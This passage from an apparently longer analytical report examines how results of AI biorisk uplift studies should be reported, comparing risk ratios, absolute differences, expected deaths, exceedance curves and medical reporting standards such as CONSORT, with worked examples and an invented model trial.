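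In the survey's scenario where AI helps half of non-experts, the forecast fell from 1.25% to 0.4% when the experts assumed that AI companies kept their models' files private and made their safeguards harder to evade, and that the law required companies selling synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. This is a relative reduction of 68% and an absolute reduction of 0.85 percentage points, or nearly nine tenths of the increase that the experts attributed to AI.

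### What forecasters expected after the laboratory trial

A later survey asked about trial results directly. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report forecasts that 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists made before they knew the outcome of the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues. The question again concerned 2028, but an outbreak could qualify if it killed at least 100,000 people or caused $1 trillion in damage.

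The median forecast was 0.3%, but the forecasters disagreed widely. The middle half of their answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold difference.

By April 2025, OpenAI's o3 model had matched the top team on the virology test, which most of the earlier panel had not expected until after 2030. The condition for the 1.5% forecast had therefore been met, at least for the test score, when the new panel was surveyed after August 2025, but that panel's median was still 0.3%. The comparison is imperfect because the panels included different people and the questions weren't identical. But it suggests that a forecast such as "if this happens, the risk will be five times as high" may be a poor guide to what forecasters will believe once it happens.

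Parry and colleagues also asked people to imagine a repeat of the trial with newer models. The table shows the median forecast for three possible results. The ratios and differences assume that 5% of the control group succeeds in each case.

| Success with AI | Task ratio | Task difference | Yearly outbreak risk | Risk ratio | Risk difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 0 points | 0.3% | 1 | 0 points |
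| 25% | 5 | 20 points | 0.7% | 2.3 | 0.4 points |
| 50% | 10 | 45 points | 1.3% | 4.3 | 1.0 points |

A fivefold uplift in the laboratory slightly more than doubles the expected risk. The three forecasts lie close to a straight line, with a yearly risk of roughly 0.2% that doesn't depend on novices' success, plus about 0.02 percentage points for each percentage point of success. We would expect this pattern if forecasters thought of novices with AI as one source of outbreaks among several, including accidents and attacks by trained scientists. Three medians are too few to establish a linear relationship, but as in Righetti's model, total risk rises by a much smaller ratio than task success.

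After learning that the trial had found no significant uplift, 26 of the 65 people who answered a second survey lowered their forecast of outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median forecast fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The forecasts also moved closer together, perhaps partly because people had seen one another's answers, so they didn't necessarily become more accurate.

### Guessing how often anyone would try

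All these figures depend on baselines that are judgments. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a review of the research, calls existing studies nascent and often speculative. The rate of attempts is the hardest factor to estimate. Righetti compared several kinds of evidence about this rate among science graduates. Cases of past terrorists who might have chosen a virus if they could have made one suggest about 0.01 attempts per million people a year. Attempts to assassinate US presidents, which he uses as a rough comparison, suggest 0.1. Some survey answers went as high as 100, though he suspects those respondents misread the question. He settled on 0.03, with a range from 0.003 to 0.3.

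Public records may also miss most attempts. About eight incidents involving the poison ricin have become public in the United States this century, or roughly one every three years. Some specialists told Righetti that the true number was above ten a year. Attempts can come in waves, so even a complete record might not predict the number of attempts in the next decade.

Forecasters have disagreed even more about the worst outcomes. In the forecasting tournament described in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, the median estimate of the chance that an engineered pathogen causes human extinction was 0.01% among superforecasters and 1% among biological risk experts.

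One response is to publish only the ratio, so that the unknown rate of attempts cancels out. In Righetti's model, it cancels only if the estimates for every group are wrong by the same factor.

| Rate of attempts | Baseline | AI case | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in the model | 0.16% | 1.13% | 7.1 | 0.97 points |
| Ten times lower in every group | 0.016% | 0.11% | 7.1 | 0.10 points |
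| Ten times lower among PhDs only | 0.05% | 0.92% | 17 | 0.86 points |
| Ten times higher among PhDs only | 1.2% | 3.2% | 2.7 | 2.0 points |

The last two rows use the ends of Righetti's range for PhDs. Between them, the ratio changes by a factor of more than six and the difference by just over two. If PhDs already attempt such attacks fairly often, the baseline is high and help for novices adds proportionally less to it. The ratio therefore depends on a judgment about who the attackers are, even though it doesn't include a rate of attempts.

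With a ratio, readers also have to judge the baseline themselves. An official who hears that AI makes an attack seven times as likely must assume a starting risk before deciding how much to spend on safeguards. Seven times the lower end of Righetti's interval, 0.02%, is 0.14% a year, and seven times the upper end, 1.4%, is 9.8%. The official will probably have less evidence for choosing a starting risk than Righetti had, and nobody else will see which one they chose. Righetti at least gives his reasons, and readers can change his assumptions in an online version of the model.

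This reply is convincing when the decision depends on the size of the risk, but some decisions don't. If two AI models would help the same people with the same steps, a company can tell which one needs stronger safeguards without knowing how often people attempt attacks. But it needs that rate, or a guess at it, to decide whether the safeguards are worth adopting.

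## Should the risk be reported as expected deaths?

Expected deaths are the best single figure for comparing the risk of an attack with other dangers or with the cost of safeguards. But reporting only this figure can mislead readers about what is likely to happen. In the model of lone attackers described above, Righetti puts the expected toll at 2,000 deaths a year now and 14,000 in the AI case. These are almost certainly medians rather than means, and the means are probably several times higher.

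### What expected deaths add to a probability

Expected deaths include severity, which attack probability leaves out, so reporting only the probability can make a large increase in risk look small. If AI or another technology also helped attackers find a more dangerous virus, Righetti's estimate of the yearly chance of an epidemic would rise only from 1.05% to 1.3%, but expected deaths would rise from 14,000 to 52,000. This is mainly because he assumes that an epidemic would then kill 10 million people instead of 2.5 million.

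A death toll also lets officials compare an attack with other risks. Righetti considers the baseline risk much smaller than other public health priorities. He thinks that tens of thousands of expected deaths a year would justify targeted safeguards, but that officials should still weigh those safeguards against needs such as preparing for natural pandemics.

To compare deaths with costs, he multiplies the 12,000 added deaths by $8.75 million, a US government figure for the value of a statistical life. Economists base such values on what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk of dying. The result is $105 billion a year, which he rounds to $100 billion. By that estimate, a safeguard that removed a tenth of the added risk would be worth about $10 billion a year. The estimate leaves out illness and economic disruption, and it applies an American value to deaths that could happen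 anywhere.

Calculating expected deaths also requires an analyst to state how deadly an attack would be, which lets readers dispute the assumption. Righetti bases his figure on natural epidemics. Most of the estimates he compares put the average toll between 1 million and 4.5 million, but the range falls to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million when he leaves out epidemics that kill more than 100 million people. An appendix to his report cites an average of about 300,000. Using that figure would cut his expected deaths by a factor of about eight, both with and without AI.

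The same multiplication can turn weak evidence into an alarming number. *Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI on the Deliberate Biological Threat Landscape* (Walsh, 2024) gives a notional example using OpenAI's GPT-4 study. It treats accuracy scores on five planning tasks as probabilities of success, multiplies them, and assumes that an attack would kill 100,000 people. This gives 500 expected deaths with the internet alone and 1,700 with a chatbot as well.

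OpenAI had found no statistically significant difference between the groups. A rise from about 3.5 to 4.4 points out of 10 on every task would produce Walsh's whole increase. His figures are deaths per attempt, not per year, because the calculation doesn't include how often people attempt attacks. Walsh acknowledges that planning an attack is different from carrying one out, and that the death toll would depend on how people and governments responded.

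### A steady toll and a rare catastrophe

Two very different hazards can have the same expected deaths. For example, a hypothetical hazard that kills 12,000 people every year has the same expected annual deaths as one with a 1 in 200 chance each year of killing 2.4 million.

| | Steady hazard | Rare hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of any deaths in a year | 100% | 0.5% |
| Deaths when it happens | 12,000 | 2.4 million |
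| Expected deaths a year | 12,000 | 12,000 |
| Chance of no deaths in fifty years | 0% | 78% |

An attack that causes an epidemic is much more like the second hazard, but "12,000 expected deaths a year" sounds like the first. An official may also reasonably consider the second hazard worse, since 2.4 million deaths at once could overwhelm hospitals and governments.

The two hazards also differ in how quickly anyone could learn whether a safeguard works. If a safeguard halved the steady hazard, the death count would fall by 6,000 in the first year. For the rare hazard, even fifty years without deaths would be weak evidence that the safeguard had helped, because halving the hazard would raise the chance of such a period only from 78% to 88%.

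For the same reason, Righetti's baseline of 2,000 expected deaths a year is compatible with the nine deaths from biological terrorism that he cites for 1970 to 2019. If the chance of an epidemic is 0.15% a year, the chance of fifty years without one is 93%.

### Median or mean?

In statistics, an expected value is a mean, but Righetti's central figures seem to be medians. His summary chart marks the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles of his estimates, and the 50th percentile is the median. The arithmetic also suggests medians, since multiplying a 1.05% chance by 2.5 million deaths gives 26,250, not his 14,000, and the same calculation for the baseline gives 3,750, not his 2,000.

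When a few values are much larger than the rest, the mean can be far above the median. Suppose a simulation produces these ten equally likely estimates of yearly deaths:

1,000; 2,000; 4,000; 8,000; 12,000; 16,000; 30,000; 60,000; 120,000; 300,000

The median is 14,000, halfway between the fifth and sixth values. The mean is 55,300, and more than half of it comes from the largest value. If that value were 600,000, the median would stay at 14,000 and the mean would rise to 85,300.

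Righetti's results are similarly uneven. In the AI case, the 90% interval runs from 1,200 to 305,000 deaths a year. Each simulation combined a possible attack probability with a possible epidemic size to give a yearly average, and about one in twenty gave an average of 305,000 or more. The toll in a single bad year could be much higher, since one epidemic could kill millions.

If the simulated results are roughly lognormal, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve, the published percentiles imply a mean of 8,000 or 9,000 deaths a year at baseline and roughly 60,000 to 80,000 in the AI case. The added deaths would then be valued at about $400 billion to $600 billion a year instead of $100 billion. The ratio between the two cases would change much less, from 7 to between 7 and 9.

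The mean is the right figure for cost-benefit analysis because it weights every outcome by its probability. But it depends heavily on the most extreme assumptions, which have the least evidence. The median is more stable, but it can leave out most of the harm. A report can give both, provided it doesn't call the median "expected deaths".

Medians can also produce odd comparisons. In the median estimates of the six specialists who reviewed Righetti's model, AI triples the chance of an epidemic but raises expected deaths by only 40%, from 5,000 to 7,000. Nothing in the AI case makes an epidemic less deadly. The mismatch can arise because the middle answer to each question may come from a different person. A writer could use the same survey to report either a tripling or a 40% increase.

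### Comparing the toll with official thresholds

Righetti says the AI case would meet the definition of "severe harm" in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. Under that definition, harm is severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. He compares this definition with his figures of 12,000 added deaths and $100 billion a year.

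This comparison mixes two quantities. OpenAI's definition describes how bad an outcome is, while expected deaths also depend on how likely it is. Every epidemic in Righetti's model kills at least 10,000 people, so it would count as severe harm whether or not AI had helped cause it. AI changes the chance of such an epidemic. A one-in-a-million yearly chance of 2.5 million deaths is only 2.5 expected deaths a year, but the outcome would still be severe.

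The dollar comparison is also doubtful. A summary in Righetti's report gives OpenAI's threshold as $100 billion, but he later quotes the definition as "hundreds of billions". His own $100 billion figure is a valuation of lives rather than an estimate of economic damage.

His other comparison is with the UK National Risk Register, which keeps likelihood and impact separate by plotting them on the two axes of a grid. Righetti places lone attacks on a similar grid and finds that AI would move them into a more concerning category. Only the likelihood changes, because he assumes that AI doesn't affect the size of an epidemic. The grid is easy to read, but its categories are broad, so a small change across a boundary can look more important than a large change within one category.

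### Can analysts assign probabilities to attackers?

Critics of quantified terrorism risk object to the probabilities used to calculate expected deaths. In 2008, a committee of the US National Research Council reviewed a Department of Homeland Security assessment of 28 biological agents. The department had asked experts for the probability of each choice a terrorist might make, such as which target to attack, and had combined these probabilities with estimates of deaths. The committee advised against using the assessment for decisions until the department had corrected the assessment's faults, which included mathematical errors.

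The committee's main objection was that the department had treated attackers' choices as random events, like earthquakes. National Research Council reviewers pointed out that the experts' probabilities for those choices did not depend on how many people an attack would kill, even though terrorists choose targets with the results in mind. The committee wanted analysts to predict an attacker's choices from the attacker's goals and the defences in place. It still considered probability suited to the task.

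The committee also criticised how the department reported its results. The National Research Council's *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment of 2006*, a chapter of the review, explains that the department divided each agent's expected deaths by the total for all agents and didn't publish the total. If there were only two agents, expected tolls of 20 and 80 deaths would appear as 0.2 and 0.8, and so would tolls of 20,000 and 80,000. A safeguard that halved every risk would leave the chart unchanged. The committee suspected that the department had meant to soften stark numbers. It accepted that nobody could predict the absolute risks precisely, but said officials needed some sense of their size.

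Five committee members further argued, in *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008), that multiplying probabilities by deaths would have made the attacks of September 11, 2001 look insignificant, because experts would have given that choice of target and weapon a very small probability. This is a good objection to judging each scenario separately, but a weaker one to expected deaths, which can be summed across scenarios. If there were 1,000 possible plots, each with a yearly chance of 1 in 100,000 and a toll of 3,000, each would account for only 0.03 expected deaths a year, but together they would account for 30.

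Attackers may also respond to the assessment itself, which is a harder problem. In *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, Brown and Cox (2011) imagine a defender who ranks five possible attacks by likelihood. An attacker who learns the ranking avoids the top two, expecting strong defences, and the bottom two, expecting to fail. The attacker therefore chooses the middle one, and the ranking is wrong because the attacker learned it. If the attacker instead adopted the defender's view of which attack was most likely to succeed, the ranking would turn out to be correct even if the defender had drawn it up at random.

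Their main example shows how much the attacker's information matters even when the assessment is secret. Attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B has a 60% chance, and either would kill a million people. The defender can spend the whole budget on defending against one attack, which cuts its death toll to 100,000, or split the budget, which cuts the toll of either attack to 200,000. If the attacker must choose now, B is the obvious choice. Defending only against B then saves 540,000 lives on average, and splitting the budget saves 480,000.

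But suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether B would work, and will switch to A if it wouldn't. Splitting the budget now saves more:

(0.6 × 800,000) + (0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000) = 576,000 lives

Defending only against B still saves 540,000 lives. Brown and Cox judge both defences by expected lives saved, so their example supports modelling attackers better, not abandoning expected deaths. When defenders don't know what attackers can find out, Brown and Cox recommend choosing the defence whose worst plausible result is least bad, which doesn't require a single probability.

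In a 2010 article, Ezell and colleagues called expected consequences a useful first indicator of terrorism risk. Brown and Cox criticised the article, and Ezell replied that they had only "repackaged" limitations it had identified. They reject that charge in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011). They also reject the suggestion that intelligence analysts can allow for what terrorists know, since attackers may know things that analysts don't. That is a good reason to use wide intervals and test several assumptions about attackers. But, as with the rate of attempts, officials who have no published estimate will have to make their own.

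Righetti's model allows for extra attempts by people whom AI encourages, but not for attackers who switch to another weapon or respond to new safeguards.

He also cites a compromise from Aven and Renn (2009), in which analysts combine numbers with a written description of the threat. In his own report, he explains why few terrorists might want to start an epidemic. Many seek publicity more than the largest possible death toll, and a contagious disease could kill their own supporters. But a person acting alone may have few supporters to protect, and some extreme ideologies favour mass death. Readers can't calculate a number from these reasons, but they can use them to judge what kind of new evidence should change an estimate.

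### How people respond to large death tolls

People's concern often doesn't grow in proportion to the number of deaths. In *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* (1997), Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues found that people valued saving 4,500 refugees more when the camp held 11,000 people than when it held 250,000. They also asked participants how many lives a medical research institute would have to save to deserve funding. The median answer was 9,000 when 15,000 people were at risk and 100,000 when 290,000 were at risk.

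The participants seem to have considered the share of people saved as well as the number. Readers might therefore take 12,000 added deaths a year more seriously when they are compared with a baseline of 2,000 than when they are compared with all the deaths in the world.

This insensitivity can change, however. In *Distributions of Observed Death Tolls Govern Sensitivity to Human Fatalities* (2009), Olivola and Sagara argue that people judge a death toll against others they have encountered. They changed participants' choices between certain and uncertain losses of life by changing which tolls the participants saw. In the chemical plant experiment described earlier, people could also distinguish very small risks when they had enough to compare them with. These results suggest that readers will judge an expected toll better if a report sets it beside the tolls of several other hazards.

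Olivola and Sagara also note that people generally prefer a gamble to a certain loss when lives are at stake. Of the two invented hazards above, many people might therefore prefer the rare catastrophe to 12,000 certain deaths a year, while an official worried about overwhelmed hospitals would prefer the reverse. Neither could make that choice from a report that gives only the figure of 12,000.

### Giving probability and severity separately

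The simplest alternative is to give the chance of an attack and the likely range of deaths if one happens. In Righetti's AI case, there is a 1.05% yearly chance of an epidemic that would probably kill between 100,000 and 10 million people.

An exceedance curve gives more detail because it shows the chance that deaths will exceed each possible number. For the steady hazard above, the yearly chance is 100% for any number below 12,000 and zero from there on. For the rare hazard, it is 0.5% for any number up to 2.4 million. The area under an exceedance curve always equals expected deaths, which are 12,000 a year for both hazards. Readers can therefore calculate expected deaths from the curve, but they couldn't reconstruct the curve if a report gave only expected deaths.

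The next table gives points on the curves for Righetti's three cases, as yearly chances out of 100,000. It uses his central probabilities and assumes that epidemic size follows a lognormal distribution with the 90% range he gives.

| Epidemic kills more than | Baseline | AI case | AI case with a more dangerous virus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 people | 150 | 1,050 | 1,300 |
| 100,000 people | 140 | 1,000 | 1,240 |
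| 1 million people | 75 | 530 | 920 |
| 10 million people | 8 | 50 | 380 |

The more dangerous virus raises the chance of any epidemic by about a quarter, but makes an epidemic that kills more than 10 million people about seven times as likely. Neither the attack probability nor expected deaths alone shows both changes.

A curve is no more certain than the estimates behind it. Under Righetti's interval for the AI case, the 1,050 in the first row could be anywhere from 150 to 12,750. Brown and Cox also include these curves, which engineers call F-N curves, among the methods that work better for earthquakes than for attackers.

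The bottom row is the least reliable, because the estimated chance of a very large epidemic depends on the few worst ones in history. Forecasters cited by Righetti thought a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100 million people was far less likely than the historical data imply. If they are right, the true curve falls faster at the high end and the mean is lower, but the chance of a smaller epidemic hardly changes.

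## What should a report on AI uplift contain?

A report on an uplift study should give the number of people who succeeded in each group, the ratio of the success rates and the difference between them, with uncertainty intervals for both. Readers also need to know who took part, what they had to do and what the control group could use. Any estimate of real attacks should appear on a separate line with its assumptions. The reporting standard for medical trials covers most of this. The standards written for AI cover parts of it or refer researchers to the medical standard.

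### What medical trials are supposed to report

CONSORT is a checklist for reports of randomised trials. The current version, the *CONSORT 2025 statement*, has 30 items. For every main and secondary outcome, a report that follows it should give the number of people analysed in each group, each group's result, and the size of the effect with a measure of precision such as a 95% confidence interval. If the outcome is yes-or-no, such as passing or failing a task, the report should give both an absolute and a relative effect.

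The companion guide, *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, reprints one line of trial results as an example to follow. Of the patients given early treatment, 429 of 1,344 (31.9%) died or depended on oxygen, compared with 514 of 1,346 (38.2%) given delayed treatment. The risk ratio is 0.84 (0.75 to 0.93) and the risk difference is −6.3 percentage points (−9.9 to −2.7). The guide recommends reporting both because a ratio alone makes an effect look larger, and a difference is harder to apply to people with a different baseline risk.

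Few researchers follow this advice. *Current practice in analysing and reporting binary outcome data*, a review of trial reports, found that only 8% gave both relative and absolute effects with intervals. *Protocol for a review of statistical methods used to estimate risk ratios* cites reviews with figures between 8% and 20%. The first paper suggests that journals should either enforce the rule or relax it, since the success rate in each group plus either measure arguably gives readers complete information. That is right for a simple trial if the report also gives the counts, which readers need to calculate the intervals.

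A report should give the raw counts and mark any figure that comes from a statistical model, because subtracting one rate from another won't reproduce a difference that the researchers have adjusted. *Reporting of cluster randomised crossover trials*, an extension of the previous CONSORT checklist, gives the example of a trial in which 2,459 of 13,415 hospital patients died on one stomach drug and 2,333 of 13,356 died on another. Subtracting the rates gives 0.86 percentage points, but the reported difference was 0.93, presumably because the researchers allowed for differences between hospitals. That gap is harmless, but in Zhang and colleagues' study of biology questions, readers can't derive the headline rates of 5% and 17% from the printed scores.

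Medicine also has a format for people who will never read a trial report, called the drug facts box. Lisa Schwartz and Steven Woloshin designed it as a short table of how often each benefit and side effect occurs with and without the drug. As Trevena and colleagues note, it uses the baseline-then-increase wording described earlier, such as "5 more women get…". Schwartz, Woloshin and Welch tested the box in two randomised trials, published in 2009. In one, 72% of people who saw the box could state a statin's absolute benefit, compared with 9% of those who saw the usual fine print from drug adverts. In the other, 68% chose the more effective of two heartburn drugs, compared with 31%. Fine print is easy to improve on, so the trials don't show that a table works better than two well-written sentences.

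### What the AI standards ask for

*STREAM (ChemBio)* has 28 criteria for benchmarks, which are tests that AI models take alone. One requires a developer to report how people scored on the same test and how many took it, or to explain why a human comparison isn't appropriate and offer another reference point. This "human baseline" shows whether a model knows more than people do. It is not the success rate of a control group, so a developer can meet the criterion without measuring uplift.

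An appendix to the standard gives preliminary advice on uplift studies. It recommends describing how the organisers chose participants, what AI training the participants had, whether the model's safeguards were on, and which effects the trial was too small to detect. It lists CONSORT among the guides researchers might borrow from, but doesn't specify any measure of effect.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* goes further by asking for group sizes, an effect in its original units with a 95% interval, and a standardised effect, which can be an odds ratio. It also tells researchers to follow CONSORT, but none of its 33 guidelines explicitly requires a risk ratio alongside a risk difference. A researcher could therefore satisfy the guideline on effect sizes by reporting a difference and an odds ratio, which is the measure that readers of the "4.16×"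 result were most likely to misunderstand.

It also offers a template for stating a result in one sentence. For the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, that sentence would be roughly: among novices attempting three core laboratory tasks, access to AI models changed the completion rate by −1.4 percentage points (−9.9 to 6.9), compared with internet access alone, over eight weeks. This sentence is good because it includes the comparator and the period, which most summaries omit. But the template has no place for the baseline, so the sentence would be the same whether 6.6% or 80% of the control group had succeeded.

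The AI documents differ on how strong the evidence must be. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends a p-value below 0.005 for a new claim about AI, ten times stricter than the usual 0.05, because early false positives could mislead a young field. (A p-value is the chance of seeing a result at least this large if AI made no difference.) *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) argues that in weapons studies a missed danger is worse than a false alarm. It proposes keeping the 0.05 threshold and requiring a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that matters for safety.

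The two rules need trials of about the same size. An ordinary trial needs about 140 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 15%, and either rule raises that to about 230. The rules differ on how to read a p-value of 0.02, which is only suggestive under the first and a warning under the second. If researchers publish the exact p-value and the interval, they don't have to choose between the rules, because readers can apply whichever one suits the decision.

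None of these AI standards has the track record of CONSORT. *Principles and Guidelines* acknowledges that nobody has yet tested whether following it improves research.

### How other people word the results

Gupta and colleagues summarise earlier uplift studies in a table with columns for sample size, design, statistical methods and main finding, but none for the comparator or the control group's success rate. One study's finding is listed as "2.53×", which is a ratio of average marks, and another's as "4.16×", which is an odds ratio for correct answers. These are different measures, but a reader would naturally conclude that the second study found more uplift. The entry for Anthropic's eight-person laboratory pilot, "No evidence of uplift", is accurate, but a reader could take it as evidence that there was none.

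Press accounts can give absolute rates. *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, reports that "only 5-7% of participants from either group" completed the core tasks in the trial by Hong and colleagues, and that AI models "didn't significantly help". These rates show that the tasks were hard for both groups, which a ratio between the groups could not show.

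The rest of the wording works less well. "Significantly" is a statistical term here, but most readers will take the phrase to mean that AI helped very little, which the trial couldn't establish. Transformer also writes that participants had help from either an AI model or the internet, when the AI-assisted group had both. A sentence of about the same length could have avoided both problems: "Five of 76 novices with internet access finished the core tasks, as did 4 of 77 who also had AI, too few to tell whether AI halves a novice's chances or doubles them."

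The same article says OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on a troubleshooting test. This rank doesn't show how far ahead the model was. If the experts' scores were close together, a small lead could put a model above nearly all of them.

### A model summary

The table reports an invented trial. The last row is separate because it depends mostly on assumptions that the trial didn't test.

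| Item | What the report says |
|---|---|
| Participants | 400 science students with no laboratory training, assigned at random |
| Task | One laboratory procedure, pass or fail, within eight weeks |
| Comparator | Internet search, with AI blocked |
| AI access | One named model with its safeguards off, plus the same internet search |
| Succeeded without AI | 10 of 200 (5%) |
| Succeeded with AI | 24 of 200 (12%) |
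| Difference | 7 percentage points (95% interval 1.5 to 12.7) |
| Ratio | 2.4 (95% interval 1.2 to 4.9) |
| Attack estimate (a judgement, not a result) | The yearly chance of a successful attack by people like these rises from about 25 in 100,000 to about 60 in 100,000. This assumes one attempt every ten years, with or without AI, and that 5% of those who pass this task complete everything else. If attempts are ten times rarer or ten times more common, the increase is 3.5 or 350 in 100,000 instead of 35. |

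The public version can describe the task in general terms. *STREAM (ChemBio)* suggests that developers give sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publish a statement from that body. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* proposes that such institutes also keep confidential records of study plans filed before each study begins. Readers who couldn't see the plan could then still trust that the researchers hadn't chosen the main outcome after seeing the results.

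Besides this table, a full report needs other information, including notes on how people used the AI, which *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* recommends. For example, after seeing ChatGPT make mistakes about equipment, the researchers suggested that a model could refuse to give instructions for specific laboratory equipment, an idea they would not have got from success rates.

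An official who has time for only two sentences could read these:

> In a trial of 400 science students, 10 of the 200 with only internet access completed a weapons-related laboratory task, compared with 24 of the 200 who also had an AI model. That is 7 more in every 100 students, though the true figure is probably between 2 and 13. The trial did not measure the chance of an attack. Analysts guess that the AI model would raise this chance from about 25 to 60 in 100,000 a year, but the increase could easily be ten times smaller or larger.

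These sentences leave out the ratio because the groups are the same size, so the official can see that 24 is more than twice 10, and because adding a ratio to both percentages made a treatment seem more effective in one health study mentioned earlier. An analyst who wants to apply the result to people with a lower baseline needs the ratio and can find it in the table.

### Which decision needs which figure?

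A company deciding whether its model has passed a threshold needs the trial result on the same scale as the threshold, with the interval and the right comparator. It doesn't need an estimate of attacks or deaths. In the invented trial, the model's result falls below both a 3-times threshold and a 10-point threshold, but both intervals extend above the limit, so the company must decide in advance which end of the interval counts.

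Uplift results can't establish whether a model has crossed a threshold if the threshold has no number. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one developer's policy 25% for how well it quantifies its thresholds, because the policy relies on uplift studies to detect "material uplift" but doesn't define how much is material. In such cases, the developer should publish the success rates both with and without AI, so that outsiders can at least judge whether the gain is material.

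Deciding whether a safeguard is worth its cost requires an absolute figure for attacks. Suppose a safeguard would halve the risk that AI adds, and an attack would kill 10,000 people. At $8.75 million a life, the US government value that Righetti uses, each attack prevented is worth $87.5 billion. The safeguard pays for itself if

added yearly chance × 0.5 × $87.5 billion > yearly cost

For a safeguard that costs $1 million a year, the added chance must be above 2.3 in 100,000. This is lower than the whole range in the table, 3.5 to 350 in 100,000, so the safeguard is worth buying even if attempts are rare. A safeguard that costs $500 million would need an added chance of about 1,140 in 100,000, which is above the whole range. At $50 million the figure is 114, and the answer depends on how often people try. (The range allows only for doubt about attempts. Doubt about the trial result, the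 later steps and the death toll would widen it.)

The ratio of 2.4 is useless in this calculation without a baseline. The p-value isn't necessary, because a probable but unproven effect can be enough to make a safeguard worth buying.

A legislator needs to know AI's total effect compared with no AI, because a law applies to the whole industry and a comparison with a rival's model could leave out most of the effect. The legislator also needs to know whether the law would reduce the total risk or only the part that AI adds. Several of the experts Transformer interviewed favour measures that have little to do with AI, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA. Screening could stop attackers whether or not they used AI, so its benefit depends on the total risk. If it stopped half of all attacks in the invented case, it would cut the yearly chance by 30 in 100,000, while halving only the part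 that AI adds would cut it by 17.5 in 100,000.

Some laws can be justified with much less evidence. A requirement to run uplift trials and publish the counts is much less burdensome than a ban, and the case for it is strongest when nobody can estimate the risk. A legislator can decide whether to impose it without knowing the probability of an attack or any one model's exact ratio.

### Do several figures overload readers?

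*CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* says the number needed to treat can be helpful, but readers understand it poorly, so a summary should leave it out. The summary can also omit the odds ratio, which readers can calculate from the counts. Trevena and colleagues see no benefit in giving both counts and percentages, but the table above gives both because counts show the size of the trial and percentages make it easier to compare groups of unequal size, which many trials have.

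Replacing the figures with words would be worse. According to Trevena and colleagues, people were 1.7 times as likely to understand a risk accurately when a patient leaflet included numbers. They give no baseline, so a reader can't tell how many more people understood. The drug facts box also suggests that ordinary consumers can use a table with a dozen or more figures if its rows and columns are clear.

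The number of outcomes is a more serious source of overload. Hong and colleagues had five tasks as well as their main outcome, and under CONSORT, a trial report should include every planned result. A summary with all of them would be hard to read, but a writer who picks a few can pick the most alarming or the most reassuring. The fairest solution is for the summary to give the outcome the researchers named as the main one before the trial, and for the full report to give the rest in the same format.

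No known experiment tests any of these formats on AI risk or on national security officials. The nearest is the British survey of health authority members described earlier, which didn't test understanding. Researchers could run such an experiment cheaply by showing officials one invented trial in several formats, then asking how many more people succeeded with AI and what the officials would do about it.

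### Does an attack estimate make a guess look like a finding?

An absolute estimate of risk can look more certain than it is, especially for biological weapons. Steph Batalis, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Transformer that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in history, so it is hard to know whether lack of knowledge is what stops people. Anthropic has said that it is "not sure how uplift measured on an evaluation translates into real world uplift". Readers can't see this doubt in a figure such as "60 in 100,000", which is an estimate but looks as solid as a count such as "24 of 200".

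Careful labelling doesn't help once somebody quotes the number without the label. The "fivefold" forecast discussed earlier, for example, came with conditions that are easy to leave out. Anyone who publishes an attack estimate should therefore give the range in the same sentence as the central figure, so that the two are harder to separate.

If a report leaves out the estimate, officials have to make their own guess. But the report can omit it when the decision doesn't depend on it, as when a company checks whether a threshold has been crossed.

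When the decision does depend on it, the report can instead state how likely an attack would have to be for the answer to change. In the $50 million case above, the report could say, "This safeguard is worth its cost if AI adds more than about 1 in 900 to the yearly chance of an attack." This threshold still depends on the assumed death toll and the value of a life, but not on an estimate of how likely an attack is. An official can ask several intelligence analysts whether they think AI adds more or less than that, which is easier to answer than a request for a probability.
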